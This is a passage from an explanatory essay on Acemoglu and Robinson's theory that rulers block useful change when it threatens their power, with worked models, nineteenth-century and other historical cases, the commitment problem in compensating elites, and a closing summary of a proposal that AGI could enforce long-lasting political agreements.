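Suppose that blocking costs 1. If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way, q and s are both 1, and the left side is 0 + 2 − 5 = −3. That is less than 1, so the monopolist allows the technology and gets 15, rather than the 11 it would get by blocking. Now suppose that it has a 0.9 chance of keeping power if it blocks and a 0.5 chance if it does not. The left side becomes 4 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, which is more than 1, so the monopolist blocks. It expects 10 from blocking and only 7.5 from allowing. The technology is equally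 productive in both cases and would bring in the same tax revenue, so the monopolist's decision changes only because of the risk to its power.

With these numbers, the monopolist blocks the technology whenever allowing it would leave the monopolist with less than a two-thirds chance of keeping power. It would stop blocking only if the tax revenue on offer doubled, from 5 to 10. If political rents (T) were 3 instead of 10, the left side would be 1.2 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.7, and the monopolist would also let the rival in. Higher old profits make blocking more attractive.

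In the model, economic losers can still sometimes have a reason to block change. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 2 per cent. The tax that raises the most revenue is then half the sale price, and it brings in more than the old profits only if the rival is more than twice as productive as the monopolist. (The figures of 2 and 5 correspond to a rival five times as productive.) The rival must be this much more productive because it is a monopolist too. It adds its own markup, the tax raises the price further, and many customers stop buying. If the rival were only 50 per cent more productive, the tax would raise 1.5, which is less than the old profits of 2. Even a monopolist whose power was perfectly secure would then block the rival if doing so cost less than 0.5. Acemoglu and Robinson state this condition, so their claim that people who keep power have no reason to block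 applies only to large enough improvements, or to rulers with a less wasteful way of taxing.

They also assume that if the monopolist loses power, nobody else takes over the government and taxes its profits. This assumption makes little difference in the example. If losing power also meant losing the old profits, the monopolist would expect 9.8 from blocking instead of 10, which is still more than 7.5.

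### A ruler whom citizens can replace

In the 2000 model, q and s are given, but in the 2006 model they follow from what citizens would do. The ruler owns no business and lives on tax. Each citizen produces an amount A, and the ruler takes a fixed share, because people would switch to work he cannot tax if he took more. A change that costs nothing to adopt multiplies A by α (alpha), so α = 1.1 means a gain of 10 per cent. The change can be a new technology or an institutional one, such as a new court that protects property or the repeal of a rule that stops people from producing.

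In each period, the ruler decides whether to allow the change. Citizens then learn how much it would cost to replace him and decide whether to do so. A ruler who loses office receives nothing from then on. His successor also chooses whether to adopt the change, and always does, because his office is already secure for that period and more output means more tax.

The cost of replacing the ruler is partly random. It averages µ (mu) times current output if he has allowed the change, and γ × µ times current output if he has blocked it, where γ (gamma) is at least 1. In both cases the actual cost can differ from the average by up to half of current output. It can even be negative, for example if the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains by removing him. So µ measures *entrenchment*, how hard it is to remove the ruler, and γ measures how much the change erodes it. If γ is 2, removing a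 ruler who has blocked the change costs twice as much on average as removing one who has allowed it.

If the ruler has allowed the change, citizens already have the benefit, so they replace him only if the cost of doing so is below zero. If he has blocked it, they know that his successor would bring it in, so they replace him whenever the cost is less than the gain, α − 1. His chance of staying in power is therefore

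P[½ + µ] if he allows the change, and

P[½ + γµ − (α − 1)] if he blocks it.

P keeps the result a valid probability. It changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Blocking thus helps the ruler by making him more costly to remove, and hurts him by giving citizens a reason to remove him. If it helps more than it hurts, allowing the change raises his chance of being replaced. Acemoglu and Robinson call this rise the *political replacement effect*. A ruler who allows the change and survives also taxes an economy that is α times as large, so he allows it if

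α × P[½ + µ] ≥ P[½ + γµ − (α − 1)].

Under this condition, the ruler's patience does not affect his choice, because both options lead to the same pattern of future income and differ only in its size and in his chance of still being in power to collect it. Olson's stationary bandit, by contrast, behaves much better if he expects and cares about a long future.

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that a planner who cared only about total output would always allow the change, because it would raise output and reduce the average loss of output from replacing the ruler. The instability that the ruler fears is thus one of the benefits to everyone else. Citizens in the model replace rulers exactly when the planner would, so all the waste comes from the ruler's decision to block the change.

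### Why blocking peaks at middling entrenchment

If the change would raise output by 10 per cent and γ is 2, the ruler's choice depends on how entrenched he is.

| Entrenchment (µ) | Chance of survival if he allows | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.50 | Allows |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.715 | 0.70 | Allows |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Blocks |
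| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allows |

At µ = 0.05, the ruler has so little advantage over a challenger that blocking the change would make him less safe, because citizens would remove him to get it. He therefore introduces it. At µ = 0.15, allowing the change lowers his chance of staying in power from 0.70 to 0.65, which is the political replacement effect, but he still allows it because the extra tax revenue is worth the risk.

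At µ = 0.2 the ruler blocks the change, because a tenth more revenue does not make up for his chance of losing office rising from 20 to 30 per cent. His incentive to block is strongest at µ = 0.3, where he is completely safe if he blocks and has a 20 per cent chance of losing office if he does not. At µ = 0.5 citizens would never find it worthwhile to remove him, even after the change, so he allows it and takes the extra revenue. With these numbers, he blocks the change only when µ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

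The upper limit depends on P. Without P, the ruler's chance of survival if he blocked at µ = 0.5 would be 1.4, and the formula would wrongly predict that he blocks. The 2006 paper also gives a simpler condition for blocking that leaves out P, so it wrongly predicts that well-entrenched rulers will block.

Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that rulers are most likely to block change when they face moderate political competition. Secure rulers may accept change, but a little more competition can make them afraid enough to block it. With much more competition, rulers accept change again, because those in real danger of losing power have to give citizens what they want. Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to interpret why some nineteenth-century European governments resisted industry and others did not.

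Rulers are less willing to block larger gains. At µ = 0.2 the ruler blocks a gain of 10 per cent but accepts one of 12 per cent. No ruler in this version of the model would refuse a change that doubled output in one step. Even a ruler with no entrenchment (µ = 0) has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the change, and a 50 per cent chance of twice the income is worth as much to him as his old income. If the threefold gain that Prescott and Parente describe came all at once, the model could explain a ruler's refusal only if he had something to lose besides a share of output.

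### Rents, skills and foreign enemies

Acemoglu and Robinson therefore give the ruler a second income, R, which he receives only while in power and which does not grow when technology improves. They have in mind the rents that landed rulers drew from an old agricultural system. They also multiply the citizens' output by h, a measure of the workforce's skills, because they assume that skills matter more in new industries than in the old sources of rent.

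A higher R makes blocking more likely, because the change would put all of R at risk and add nothing to it. The ruler at µ = 0.15 accepted the change when tax was his only income. But if he values income in the next period at 90 per cent of income today, he blocks it once R exceeds about 35 per cent of his tax revenue. A ruler with large enough rents may block even a change that would double output, if it would weaken his hold on power enough.

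A ruler is less likely to block a change when the workforce is more skilled, because the change then raises tax revenue by more. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that education may also help people organise against him, so a ruler who fears being replaced may hold back the schooling that would have made him more willing to accept change.

Rents also affect how long blocking lasts. In the basic model, the level of technology doesn't affect the ruler's decision, so if one ruler blocks, all his successors do too. Each adopts the change on taking office and then refuses any more, so the country advances only when a ruler loses power. With rents, blocking may eventually end. Each new ruler raises output a little, while R stays the same and so shrinks relative to tax revenue. Once output passes a certain level, no ruler wants to block, though reaching that level may take a very long time.

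Even a small threat of foreign invasion can change the ruler's decision. Acemoglu and Robinson add another country that may invade, and is more likely to succeed if the ruler's own country is technologically behind. An invasion, like a revolt, removes the ruler. At µ = 0.2, blocking was worth 0.80 to the ruler and allowing the change was worth 0.77. If blocking left him with a 4 per cent chance of being invaded and the change would remove that danger, the value of blocking would fall to 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.768, and he would allow the change. If invasion were equally likely either way, both values would fall by the same proportion and he would still block.

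### What the results depend on

The ruler would block the change only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that the change weakens his position. Otherwise he would always allow it, because it would please citizens and raise his revenue. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this weakening and do not derive it, but they describe several ways it could happen.

One reason is that the change makes the ruler's rivals rich, and they spend the money on competing for power. Another is that the ruler may no longer know where to station his troops. Suppose he has 100 units of troops and ten regions, and knows which two are likely to rebel. He puts 50 units in each of the two. After a big economic change, he no longer knows which two they are, so he has to put 10 units in every region. If two regions still rebel, and a revolt succeeds 5 per cent of the time against 50 units and 20 per cent of the time against 10,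 his risk of losing power rises from about 10 per cent to 36 per cent, even though nobody has become more hostile to him.

The remaining explanation is that change may remove a ruler's advantage over challengers. A ruler who has survived for some time is probably well suited to current conditions, since those who were not have already lost office. If conditions change, he may be no better suited to the new ones than an average challenger.

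Highly entrenched rulers, such as one at µ = 0.5, accept change in the model because they would still be safe after it. Being secure beforehand is not enough. A dictator whom nobody can remove today, but who would have only a 70 per cent chance of surviving the change, would expect 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 from accepting it and 1 from blocking it, so he would block it. The model leaves out rulers like him because it assumes that the change divides a ruler's entrenchment by a fixed number, γ, so anyone who starts with enough still has enough afterwards. A change that could bring down even the strongest ruler would not fit that assumption, and the strongest rulers might then resist it hardest.

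Competition makes rulers with little entrenchment accept change only because citizens expect a challenger to introduce it. If citizens instead expected a new ruler to keep a change that had already happened but not to introduce one, they would have no special reason to remove a ruler who blocked it. With the numbers used above, blocking would then begin at about µ = 0.06 instead of 0.17, so many more of these rulers would refuse the change.

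The model also assumes that a ruler who loses office gets nothing, that nobody can credibly promise to compensate him, and that he is one person facing one body of citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that some elites were secure because they had formed coalitions with other groups, and that their theory needs to explain how such coalitions form. They also wanted a single model of both elections and armed revolts, and said in 2006 that none existed.

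In the 2019 paper they go further than either model, writing that elites "never willingly create inclusive institutions", meaning institutions that spread power and opportunity widely, and that other people have to force them to. But in the 2006 model, secure rulers and fiercely challenged ones both accept change without being overthrown. Both positions can be right because they concern different kinds of change. A railway or a commercial court may weaken a ruler as a side effect, but a strong enough ruler can still keep power. A reform that hands his authority to someone else removes the entrenchment that would have protected him.

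## Does the historical record support the political-loser hypothesis?

Historians have documented several rulers who refused useful changes because they feared losing power. It is harder to show that these refusals explain why some countries industrialised late, and there is no good estimate of how often threatened rulers behave this way. Much of the evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe, as do most of the cases Acemoglu and Robinson use to illustrate their theory.

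### Landowners and railways

In the 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson compare how much railway track countries had in 1850. Their 2006 paper adds Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100.

| | Railway track in 1850 (km) | Industrial output per person, 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,518 | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Britain | 9,797 | 16 | 64 | 115 |
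| Germany | 5,856 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Habsburg empire | 1,357 | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 501 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Landowners held political power in all four European countries when industrialisation began. Factories and towns would draw workers off the land, raising wages and lowering rents. If the prospect of economic loss were enough to make elites block change, landowners should have resisted industry in all four. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they resisted only where industry also threatened their power.

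British landowners had been secure since the settlement of 1688, and the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. They conceded the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884, slowly enough to keep much of their influence. Many also had money outside agriculture, and Parliament limited what anyone in office could take for themselves. In the 2006 model's terms, they had high entrenchment and low rents from office.

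The Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, became secure later. Before 1848 they opposed factories in the eastern provinces because they feared the spread of socialism, and the Prussian state distrusted railways. From the 1850s they allied with industrialists. The German Empire, founded in 1871, gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in its federal council, enough for the Prussian elite to block most laws it disliked. Tariffs later protected the Junkers' crops from foreign competition. On this account, they could let industry grow because they expected to stay in power and make up their losses.

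Russia and Austria were absolute monarchies whose landowners drew large incomes from peasants' compulsory labour. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, describes Russian serfdom as the harshest in Europe. Under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, Russia built a single railway line. Historians quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson say his government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let them move about, and that education would create opponents of the monarchy. The Austrian emperor Francis I turned down a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the empire got its first one only after he died in 1835.

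### Defeat and foreign pressure

Russian policy changed after the country lost the Crimean War in 1856. The new tsar, Alexander II, concluded that technological backwardness left Russia open to attack. He began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. Industry and unrest then grew quickly, and the unrest led to the revolution of 1905. Acemoglu and Robinson take this to confirm that the old elite had been right to be afraid.

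Japan's rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had almost closed the country to foreign trade. In 1842 Britain defeated China in the Opium War, and in 1853 an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay. Japan's leaders began to industrialise in response, and the new government that took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868 continued the effort. It broke the power of the great lords, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to it, and adopted a Prussian-style constitution that kept a small group in control.

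Acemoglu and Robinson present Japan as a case of rulers who modernised while strengthening their hold on power. This is true of the oligarchs who took power in 1868, but the shogunate, which had first opened the country, fell that year. An oligarchy can remain strong after a reform even if its current leaders lose power, and those leaders are the ones who have to agree to the reform.

### How far these cases go

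Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say firmer conclusions would need statistical tests. Their main claim is that they found direct historical evidence that fear of losing power influenced rulers' decisions. The statements of Francis I and the policies of Nicholas I support that claim. The comparison between countries is weaker, partly because of details in the two papers.

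British land rents and land prices rose during the first half of the nineteenth century, despite industrialisation, and fell only from the 1870s. Landowners were not yet losing money when they could still have stopped the railways, so the economic-loser view would also predict that they let the railways go ahead. The British case therefore doesn't show, as it was meant to, that landowners will accept an economic loss if their power is safe.

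The German railway figure is also awkward, because Germany already had more than four times as much track as the Habsburg empire in 1850, before the alliance that is supposed to have made the Junkers secure. The 2000 paper suggests that Prussia's landowners had less to lose because Prussia had freed its serfs early in the century and had a more open political system. That may be right, but it attributes the early railways to low rents rather than secure power.

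Much of the gap between Germany and the Habsburg empire also opened after the period of resistance. German industrial output per person was 1.4 times the Habsburg figure in 1860 and 2.7 times in 1913. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own account, the Habsburg government promoted industry vigorously from the 1850s. Earlier resistance might have done lasting damage, for example by leaving the workforce poorly educated, but something else might equally have held the empire back.

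### Did the Habsburg state hold industry back?

Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that most historians blamed the state for Austria-Hungary's slow growth. Cvrcek's *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* describes the work of economic historians who reconstructed the production figures and disagreed about how much the state's policies mattered. If the old regime had been the main obstacle, output should have grown faster after the revolution of 1848, which brought down the chancellor, Prince Metternich, and ended the peasants' compulsory labour. John Komlos found no noticeable change in the trend of industrial and mining output around that time. David Good and Richard Rudolph also concluded that 1848 made little economic difference. Removing the customs barrier between Austria and Hungary in 1850 added only about 1 or 2 per cent to national product.

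Cvrcek accepts that output did not rise sharply, but thinks that earlier researchers looked for the damage in the wrong place. Before 1848, Austria had a modern civil code and a fairly predictable administration. It also had strict censorship, a classical school curriculum and a ban on most associations that lacked official permission. The government used censorship and the curriculum to preserve public order, but Cvrcek argues that these policies also kept practical knowledge from the people who could have used it.

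To test this, he searched 259 annual series covering 1815 to 1875 for changes in trend during the revolutionary years. Output, living standards and prices mostly kept to their earlier trends. Periodicals and technical schooling expanded sharply, and associations that spread practical knowledge grew too. The number of *Realschulen*, secondary schools that taught technical subjects, rose from 9 in 1850 to 31 in 1860. After a reform in 1849, their pupils could spend a sixth year studying machines, including steam engines.

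Cvrcek then compared the 209 districts of Bohemia, using surveys of steam engines from before and after the revolution. Districts that sent more pupils to the *Realschulen* adopted more engines. But an industrial district might send more pupils because it already had engines, so he also predicted the number of pupils from the district's factories and mines in 1841, its distance from each school, and the number of pupils each school took. Using these predictions, he estimates that the growth in schooling raised the pace of adoption in an average district from almost nothing to about one new engine every two and a half years.

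This estimate may be too high. A district with many factories in 1841 would probably have installed more steam engines in the 1850s regardless of where the schools were, and the method cannot fully separate this growth from the effect of schooling. The changes in the press and the schools are much clearer, since many followed directly from new laws.

If Cvrcek is right, the Habsburg state slowed industry largely as a side effect of controlling what people could read and learn. This fits the political-loser hypothesis, because the controls were there to protect the regime. The regime's policies after the failed revolution fit it less well. Emperor Franz Joseph restored absolute rule in 1851 but kept most of the school reform. His 1852 press law focused on political periodicals and left scientific and professional journals fairly free if they avoided policy. A regime that feared revolution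 had found that it could let technical knowledge spread while still policing political discussion.

Habsburg officials also changed their minds about what was dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the Austrian aristocracy expected modernisation to dissolve the ties that held a multinational empire together. Medved, who studied Austrian economic thought in the 1850s, found that the regime's thinkers by then expected capitalism to make the empire's separate nationalities matter less, by creating a middle class across the whole empire. In the 2006 model, the ruler knows how much a change will weaken him, but real rulers have to guess, and in Austria their guesses differed a good deal within a few decades.

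### Prussia's bargain

Prussia is the best-documented case against the hypothesis. *An Analytical Narrative of Capitalist Transformation in Germany* (Wegner, 2014) compares it with Austria. Until 1848 neither monarch had to obey a constitution, and the nobility kept its privileges in both countries. Both had also felt a foreign threat, since Napoleon had defeated them. Yet Prussia introduced freedom of business in 1810 and then made further economic reforms, while Austria did much less. From 1820 to 1870, income per person grew by 1.1 per cent a year in Germany and 0.7 per cent in Austria.

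Wegner attributes the difference to how the reforms came about. The German states competed with one another, and a state with a weak economy might not survive. This competition gave monarchs, but not their landowners, a reason to want growth. It also strengthened a civil service influenced by Adam Smith, and its officials struck a bargain with the nobility. The nobles accepted a market economy, and in return they kept their property and sometimes gained more. They benefited at first, but the reformers expected and intended the new economy to undermine their position later.

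So a ruling class with the power to resist accepted a change designed to weaken it. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that the nobles felt secure enough to take the risk, or did not foresee the threat. The second reply seems plausible on Wegner's account, since the nobles benefited from the bargain immediately and the threat was decades away.

Wegner (2015), in *Defensive modernization in Germany and in the Habsburg Empire*, attributes Austria's delay to the emperor's dependence on nobles of many nationalities. To secure their loyalty, he let them keep their privileges and protected markets. That is closer to Olson's account of groups guarding their income than to a ruler blocking industry out of fear. The two explanations are also hard to separate in Acemoglu and Robinson's later work. Their 2012 book, *Why Nations Fail*, as quoted by Wegner, describes the elites who opposed industry as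 "the clear economic losers from industrialization".

The Hungarian gentry wanted reform because it feared for its position. In a thesis on economic thought in the region, Medved argues that the gentry was ready to start the move to capitalism in response to its social decline and to competition from an industrialising Austria.

### A closed council and a delayed printing press

In Venice, an elite restricted politics itself. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, studied the city from about 800 to 1600. Long-distance trade at first enriched a broad group of merchants, who used their new wealth to end hereditary succession to the office of Doge in 1032 and to establish a parliament in 1172. They also developed the *colleganza*, a contract under which an investor at home paid for a merchant's voyage and shared the profit. This let people without capital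 enter the trade.

By the end of the thirteenth century, a small group in Venice had become extraordinarily rich. Over nearly four decades after 1297, it made seats in the parliament hereditary and put up barriers to the most profitable trade. Puga and Trefler traced this process using the names of 8,103 parliamentarians and their families' use of the *colleganza*. They argue that trade changed who had wealth, which then changed who had power.

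The Venetian evidence is unusually detailed, and it concerns access to a governing assembly, which is closer to binding deliberation than access to a railway. It does not settle whether the merchants were protecting their power or their profits, because they restricted access to both at the same time. It also shows that people's attitude to open institutions can depend on how much power they hold. Merchants had demanded a parliament when it limited the Doge, but the richest of them closed it to others once they were in control.

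The Ottoman sultans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Ottoman Turkish. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), attribute the difference to how the sultans justified their rule. Religious authorities told people that the sultan was legitimate, which made it cheaper for him to govern and collect taxes. Printing threatened those authorities' influence, and so indirectly the sultan's rule, whereas better guns did not. The sultans permitted printing in the eighteenth century, after they had found other sources of legitimacy.

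The political-loser hypothesis explains why one ruler would accept some technologies and refuse others, which a general dislike of novelty would not. But the evidence is a historical comparison, and a lack of presses doesn't prove there was demand for them. In a society with few readers, printers might have found little business even with the sultan's permission.

### Could any case count against the theory?

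In *Leave it to losers*, a blog post on this research, Tucker complains that Acemoglu and his co-authors' models "appear to point in every direction at once". In some of their accounts, progress came from deals that reassured the old elite, and in others it came from revolution. The 2006 model is open to a similar complaint, because it predicts blocking only when rulers are moderately entrenched. If a historian decides how secure a ruler was only after learning what he did, every case will fit the model. For example, a historian could explain the Hungarian gentry's support for reform by calling the gentry very insecure, but could equally have explained resistance by calling it moderately secure.

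The case of Nicholas I shows how much room for judgement there is in deciding how entrenched a ruler was. He appointed every minister himself, and no policy could go ahead without his agreement. Most people would call such a ruler entrenched, but the theory requires him to have been only moderately so. Acemoglu and Robinson can cite the failed revolt of 1825 as evidence that he was vulnerable. Yet the theory counts Britain's rulers as secure, even though they faced the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, in the 1840s.

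Besides entrenchment, five factors can alter a ruler's choice in the model: rents, skills, foreign threats, the size of the gain and how far a change weakens the ruler. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to five countries. They give reasons for each classification, and several of those reasons concern events before the ruler's decision. But with six factors and only five countries, it would be hard to find a combination that the model could not accommodate.

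The remedy is to measure political competition separately from reform, as Acemoglu and Robinson asked other studies to do. *Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra, 2013) did this for 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. According to *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, a Reason magazine article about the study, the researchers measured economic reform with the Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom, which runs up to 10, and political competition on a scale from −10 (total autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

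They found the pattern the model predicts. Governments at both ends of the political scale tended to liberalise, and those in the middle tended not to. More corrupt governments were less likely to reform, as the model implies if corruption is a sign of high rents. Governments at greater risk of international violence were more likely to reform. Contrary to the model, the population's level of education made little difference.

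This is the strongest evidence for the theory as a general pattern, because the researchers did not choose countries for having blocked something. However, the political scale is a doubtful measure of how secure rulers are. It measures how democratic a country's institutions are, and a dictator whose country scores −10 may be about to fall. Countries with middling scores are often in political upheaval, which could delay reform even if nobody tried to stop it.

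Political scores alone could not have shown which of the magazine's own two examples would block reform. The magazine cites Singapore, which scored −2, as an entrenched regime that liberalised, and Algeria, which scored +2, as an insecure regime that did not. Both scores are near the middle of the scale. Singapore's economic freedom score rose by 0.95 between 1970 and 2010, and Algeria's rose by 1.06 between 1980 and 2010, although Algeria started from a much lower level.

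Economic liberalisation is also different from giving up power. On the latter, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains the Nobel award to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson, finds strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and are more likely after large popular mobilisations. This fits the laureates' broader view that elites give way under pressure, but it does not show how those elites would have acted without that pressure.

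### How often do threatened rulers block change?

Researchers have usually studied these cases because something had already gone wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson began by asking why countries such as Russia and Austria-Hungary failed to adopt technologies that would have made them richer. Others study Venice because its council closed, and Ottoman printing because it came so late. Such cases can show that blocking happens and how it works, but not how common it is.

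To estimate how often rulers blocked useful changes that threatened their power, someone would need a list of every time they faced such a change, including the times they let it through. Suppose historians know of 20 clear cases of blocking. Those would be 80 per cent of the total if rulers faced such a change 25 times, but only 10 per cent if they faced one 200 times. Changes that rulers accepted without a struggle leave fewer records, so the known cases probably make blocking look more common than it was.

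There is also an error in the other direction, of the kind Moe found in New Orleans. A tsar's minister who wanted a railway but knew the tsar opposed railways might never have written a proposal, so historians would have no refusal to count. Nobody knows which error is larger.

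## Why are threatened elites not simply paid to accept change?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, a ruler who loses office gets nothing, even if the change would make the country rich enough to compensate him. Acemoglu defended that assumption in a separate paper, and his defense depends on whether anyone would believe a promise of payment.

### The political Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade their way to the most productive arrangement, regardless of who owned what at the start. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door £100 a week, and a filter would cost £40. The laundry will pay for the filter if the factory has a right to emit smoke, and the factory will pay if the laundry has a right to clean air. The filter is installed in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

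The *political Coase theorem* applies the same reasoning to power. If a policy would make a society better off overall, its supporters can compensate those who could block it, so the society should adopt it whoever rules. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, traces limited versions of the idea to Gary Becker, who thought that competition between pressure groups pushes governments towards efficient policies, and to Donald Wittman, who argued that democracies with rational voters generally produce efficient results. In a modified version, leaders want what is best for the country but may be mistaken about what that is.

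Acemoglu's evidence against both versions includes the division of Korea. In 1950 the North and the South had about the same income per person, roughly $770 in 1990 prices. By the end of the century the South's was more than ten times the North's. North Korea's leaders may have chosen their policies in the 1950s because they were honestly mistaken about communism, but by the 1980s or 1990s they could see that the policies were failing and still kept them. This is good evidence that governments knowingly keep bad policies, but it doesn't show that North Korea's leaders would have accepted a pension if they could have trusted the people offering it.

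### Why the ruler turns down a good offer

Suppose that national income is 100 a year, of which the ruler takes 20. A reform would raise it to 130, but only if he hands over power. The bargain has three moves:

1. The citizens promise him 30 a year if he goes.
2. The ruler hands over power, or refuses.
3. If he has gone, the citizens pay him, or keep the money.

| | Ruler gets | Citizens get |
|---|---|---|
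| He refuses | 20 | 80 |
| He goes and they pay | 30 | 100 |
| He goes and they do not pay | 0 | 130 |

Both sides prefer the second outcome to the first. But once the ruler has gone, the citizens gain 30 by breaking their promise, and they now control the courts and police that would have made them keep it. The ruler foresees this, so he refuses, and the country loses 30 a year.

A bigger promise helps only if he has some trust in the citizens. To accept 30, he must think they are at least two-thirds likely to pay. The citizens could offer at most 50 without ending up worse off than before, and he would accept that if he thought they were at least 40 per cent likely to pay. Below 40 per cent, no offer works. Paying him first doesn't work either, because he could take the money and stay.

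The ruler might instead keep power and promise to leave the citizens most of the gains. But he could break that promise too because, as Olson pointed out, no court has authority over an autocrat. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem. People usually rely on the state to enforce their contracts, so neither side can enforce one against whoever controls the state.

The ruler in his model can use any kind of tax or transfer, so clumsy taxation cannot cause blocking, as it partly did in the 2000 model. If either side could make binding promises, the economy would reach its most productive level, and the distribution of power would affect only how much each side got. When neither side can make such promises and no one remembers past behaviour, the ruler seizes whatever he can, so the citizens switch to less productive work that he cannot tax.

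### Promises that hold without a court

Olson's stationary bandit takes less now so that he can keep collecting later, and the same motive can make a ruler keep a promise. Suppose that in Acemoglu's model the citizens produce 1 unit a year that the ruler could seize, and would give up taxable work if he taxed them more than 0.2. If he values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, collecting 0.2 every year is worth 2 to him. Seizing everything once is worth only 1, because the citizens will not trust him again, so he keeps his promise.

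If he also has a 15 per cent chance of losing power each year whatever he does, the stream of taxes is worth only about 0.85, so he seizes everything. But if citizens can easily act to remove a ruler who breaks his word, and are likely to succeed, his promises become easier to believe. Such checks can therefore help him strike a bargain, even though a general fear of being overthrown makes bargaining harder.

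A former ruler is in a much weaker position than citizens to enforce a bargain. Citizens can punish a sitting ruler by withdrawing their work, but a retired ruler has nothing similar to withdraw. Reputation therefore protects what the citizens were promised better than what he was promised.

*The Political Coase Theorem* tested part of this in a laboratory, with people playing the two sides. Groups did better when players had a greater ability to make commitments, even when only one side could commit itself and when the players had to redistribute political power to use the opportunity. The result supports the mechanism, though a player who gives up power in a laboratory risks far less than a government does.

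### Two groups that were paid

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 set aside £20 million for slave owners, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The Treasury borrowed £15 million of it in 1835. The roughly 800,000 people the Act freed received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without wages, as "apprentices", for up to six years.

The owners could rely on this promise because it came from an established body rather than one they had just put in power. Parliament already ruled the colonies, had a long record of paying its debts, and included some slave owners. It could also hold the owners to their side of the deal, since no colony's owners received any money until the colony had passed suitable laws of its own. The owners also had reasons to settle, since there had been a major uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 and the Reform Act of 1832 had reduced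 their numbers in the House of Commons.

The planters received the cash, but the benefits they expected later were less secure. Colonial legislatures, under pressure from Britain, ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early for field workers. From 1846 Parliament phased out the tariff advantage colonial sugar had over foreign sugar. The planters had counted on that advantage, but Parliament had never guaranteed it as it had the £20 million.

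Emancipation cost the owners property, income and their legal command over the people they had enslaved, but it left them in control of colonial government. In Jamaica, planters dominated the elected assembly until 1865, when it voted to abolish itself after the Morant Bay rebellion and Britain imposed direct rule. The owners were therefore mainly economic losers in the sense used here, although owning people is also a form of power.

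Japan's samurai lost much more. They were a hereditary warrior class, and their lords paid them stipends. When the new Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over paying the stipends, which then made up about a third of its spending. Two years later it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on military service. In 1876 it forced them to exchange their stipends for government bonds, and issued about 174 million yen in bonds to some 310,000 people. Holders of small stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years' income, and holders of the largest received about five years' worth.

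This resembles the three-move example. The government took on an obligation to the samurai, the samurai lost the means of enforcing it, and the government then rewrote the terms. It still paid interest on the bonds and eventually redeemed them, perhaps partly because its leaders were mostly former samurai and it needed people to trust its debt. But no one outside the government could make it protect the bonds' value. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the fixed interest payments bought about half as much rice.

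Some samurai fought back. The conscript army defeated their largest revolt, in Satsuma in 1877, which came after they had lost their stipends, their military role and the right to wear swords in public. The former lords received much larger bonds than the samurai, and after 1884 many gained titles and later seats in a new upper house, so they recovered a little of their power as well as their income.

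Neither case shows a ruling group selling its power at an agreed price. The slave owners sold property to a government that already had authority over them, and the samurai received their bonds when they could no longer refuse.

### What AI could add

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could serve as the missing enforcer. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Groups that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them enough power, including military power, to enforce it. In the three-move example, such a system would pay the former ruler his 30 a year even if the citizens changed their minds. If he trusted it to do so, he would give up power, because 30 is more than the 20 he would get by staying.

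Human enforcers of an agreement die, take bribes and reinterpret their instructions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways AI systems might avoid these problems. Computers can store many copies of the agreement and correct any that become corrupted, so the text need not degrade over millions of years. The enforcement system could also preserve whole artificial minds that understood what the parties had meant. If an unforeseen dispute arose, it could run fresh copies of those minds, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. For routine work, it could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, or have many of them vote so that random changes in their values cancelled out.

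They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, though they do not predict that anyone will do this. They are confident that information could be stored for that long, but less confident about giving AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They think it more likely than not that an institution could keep its values from drifting afterwards, but they have no proof that they have identified every cause of drift.

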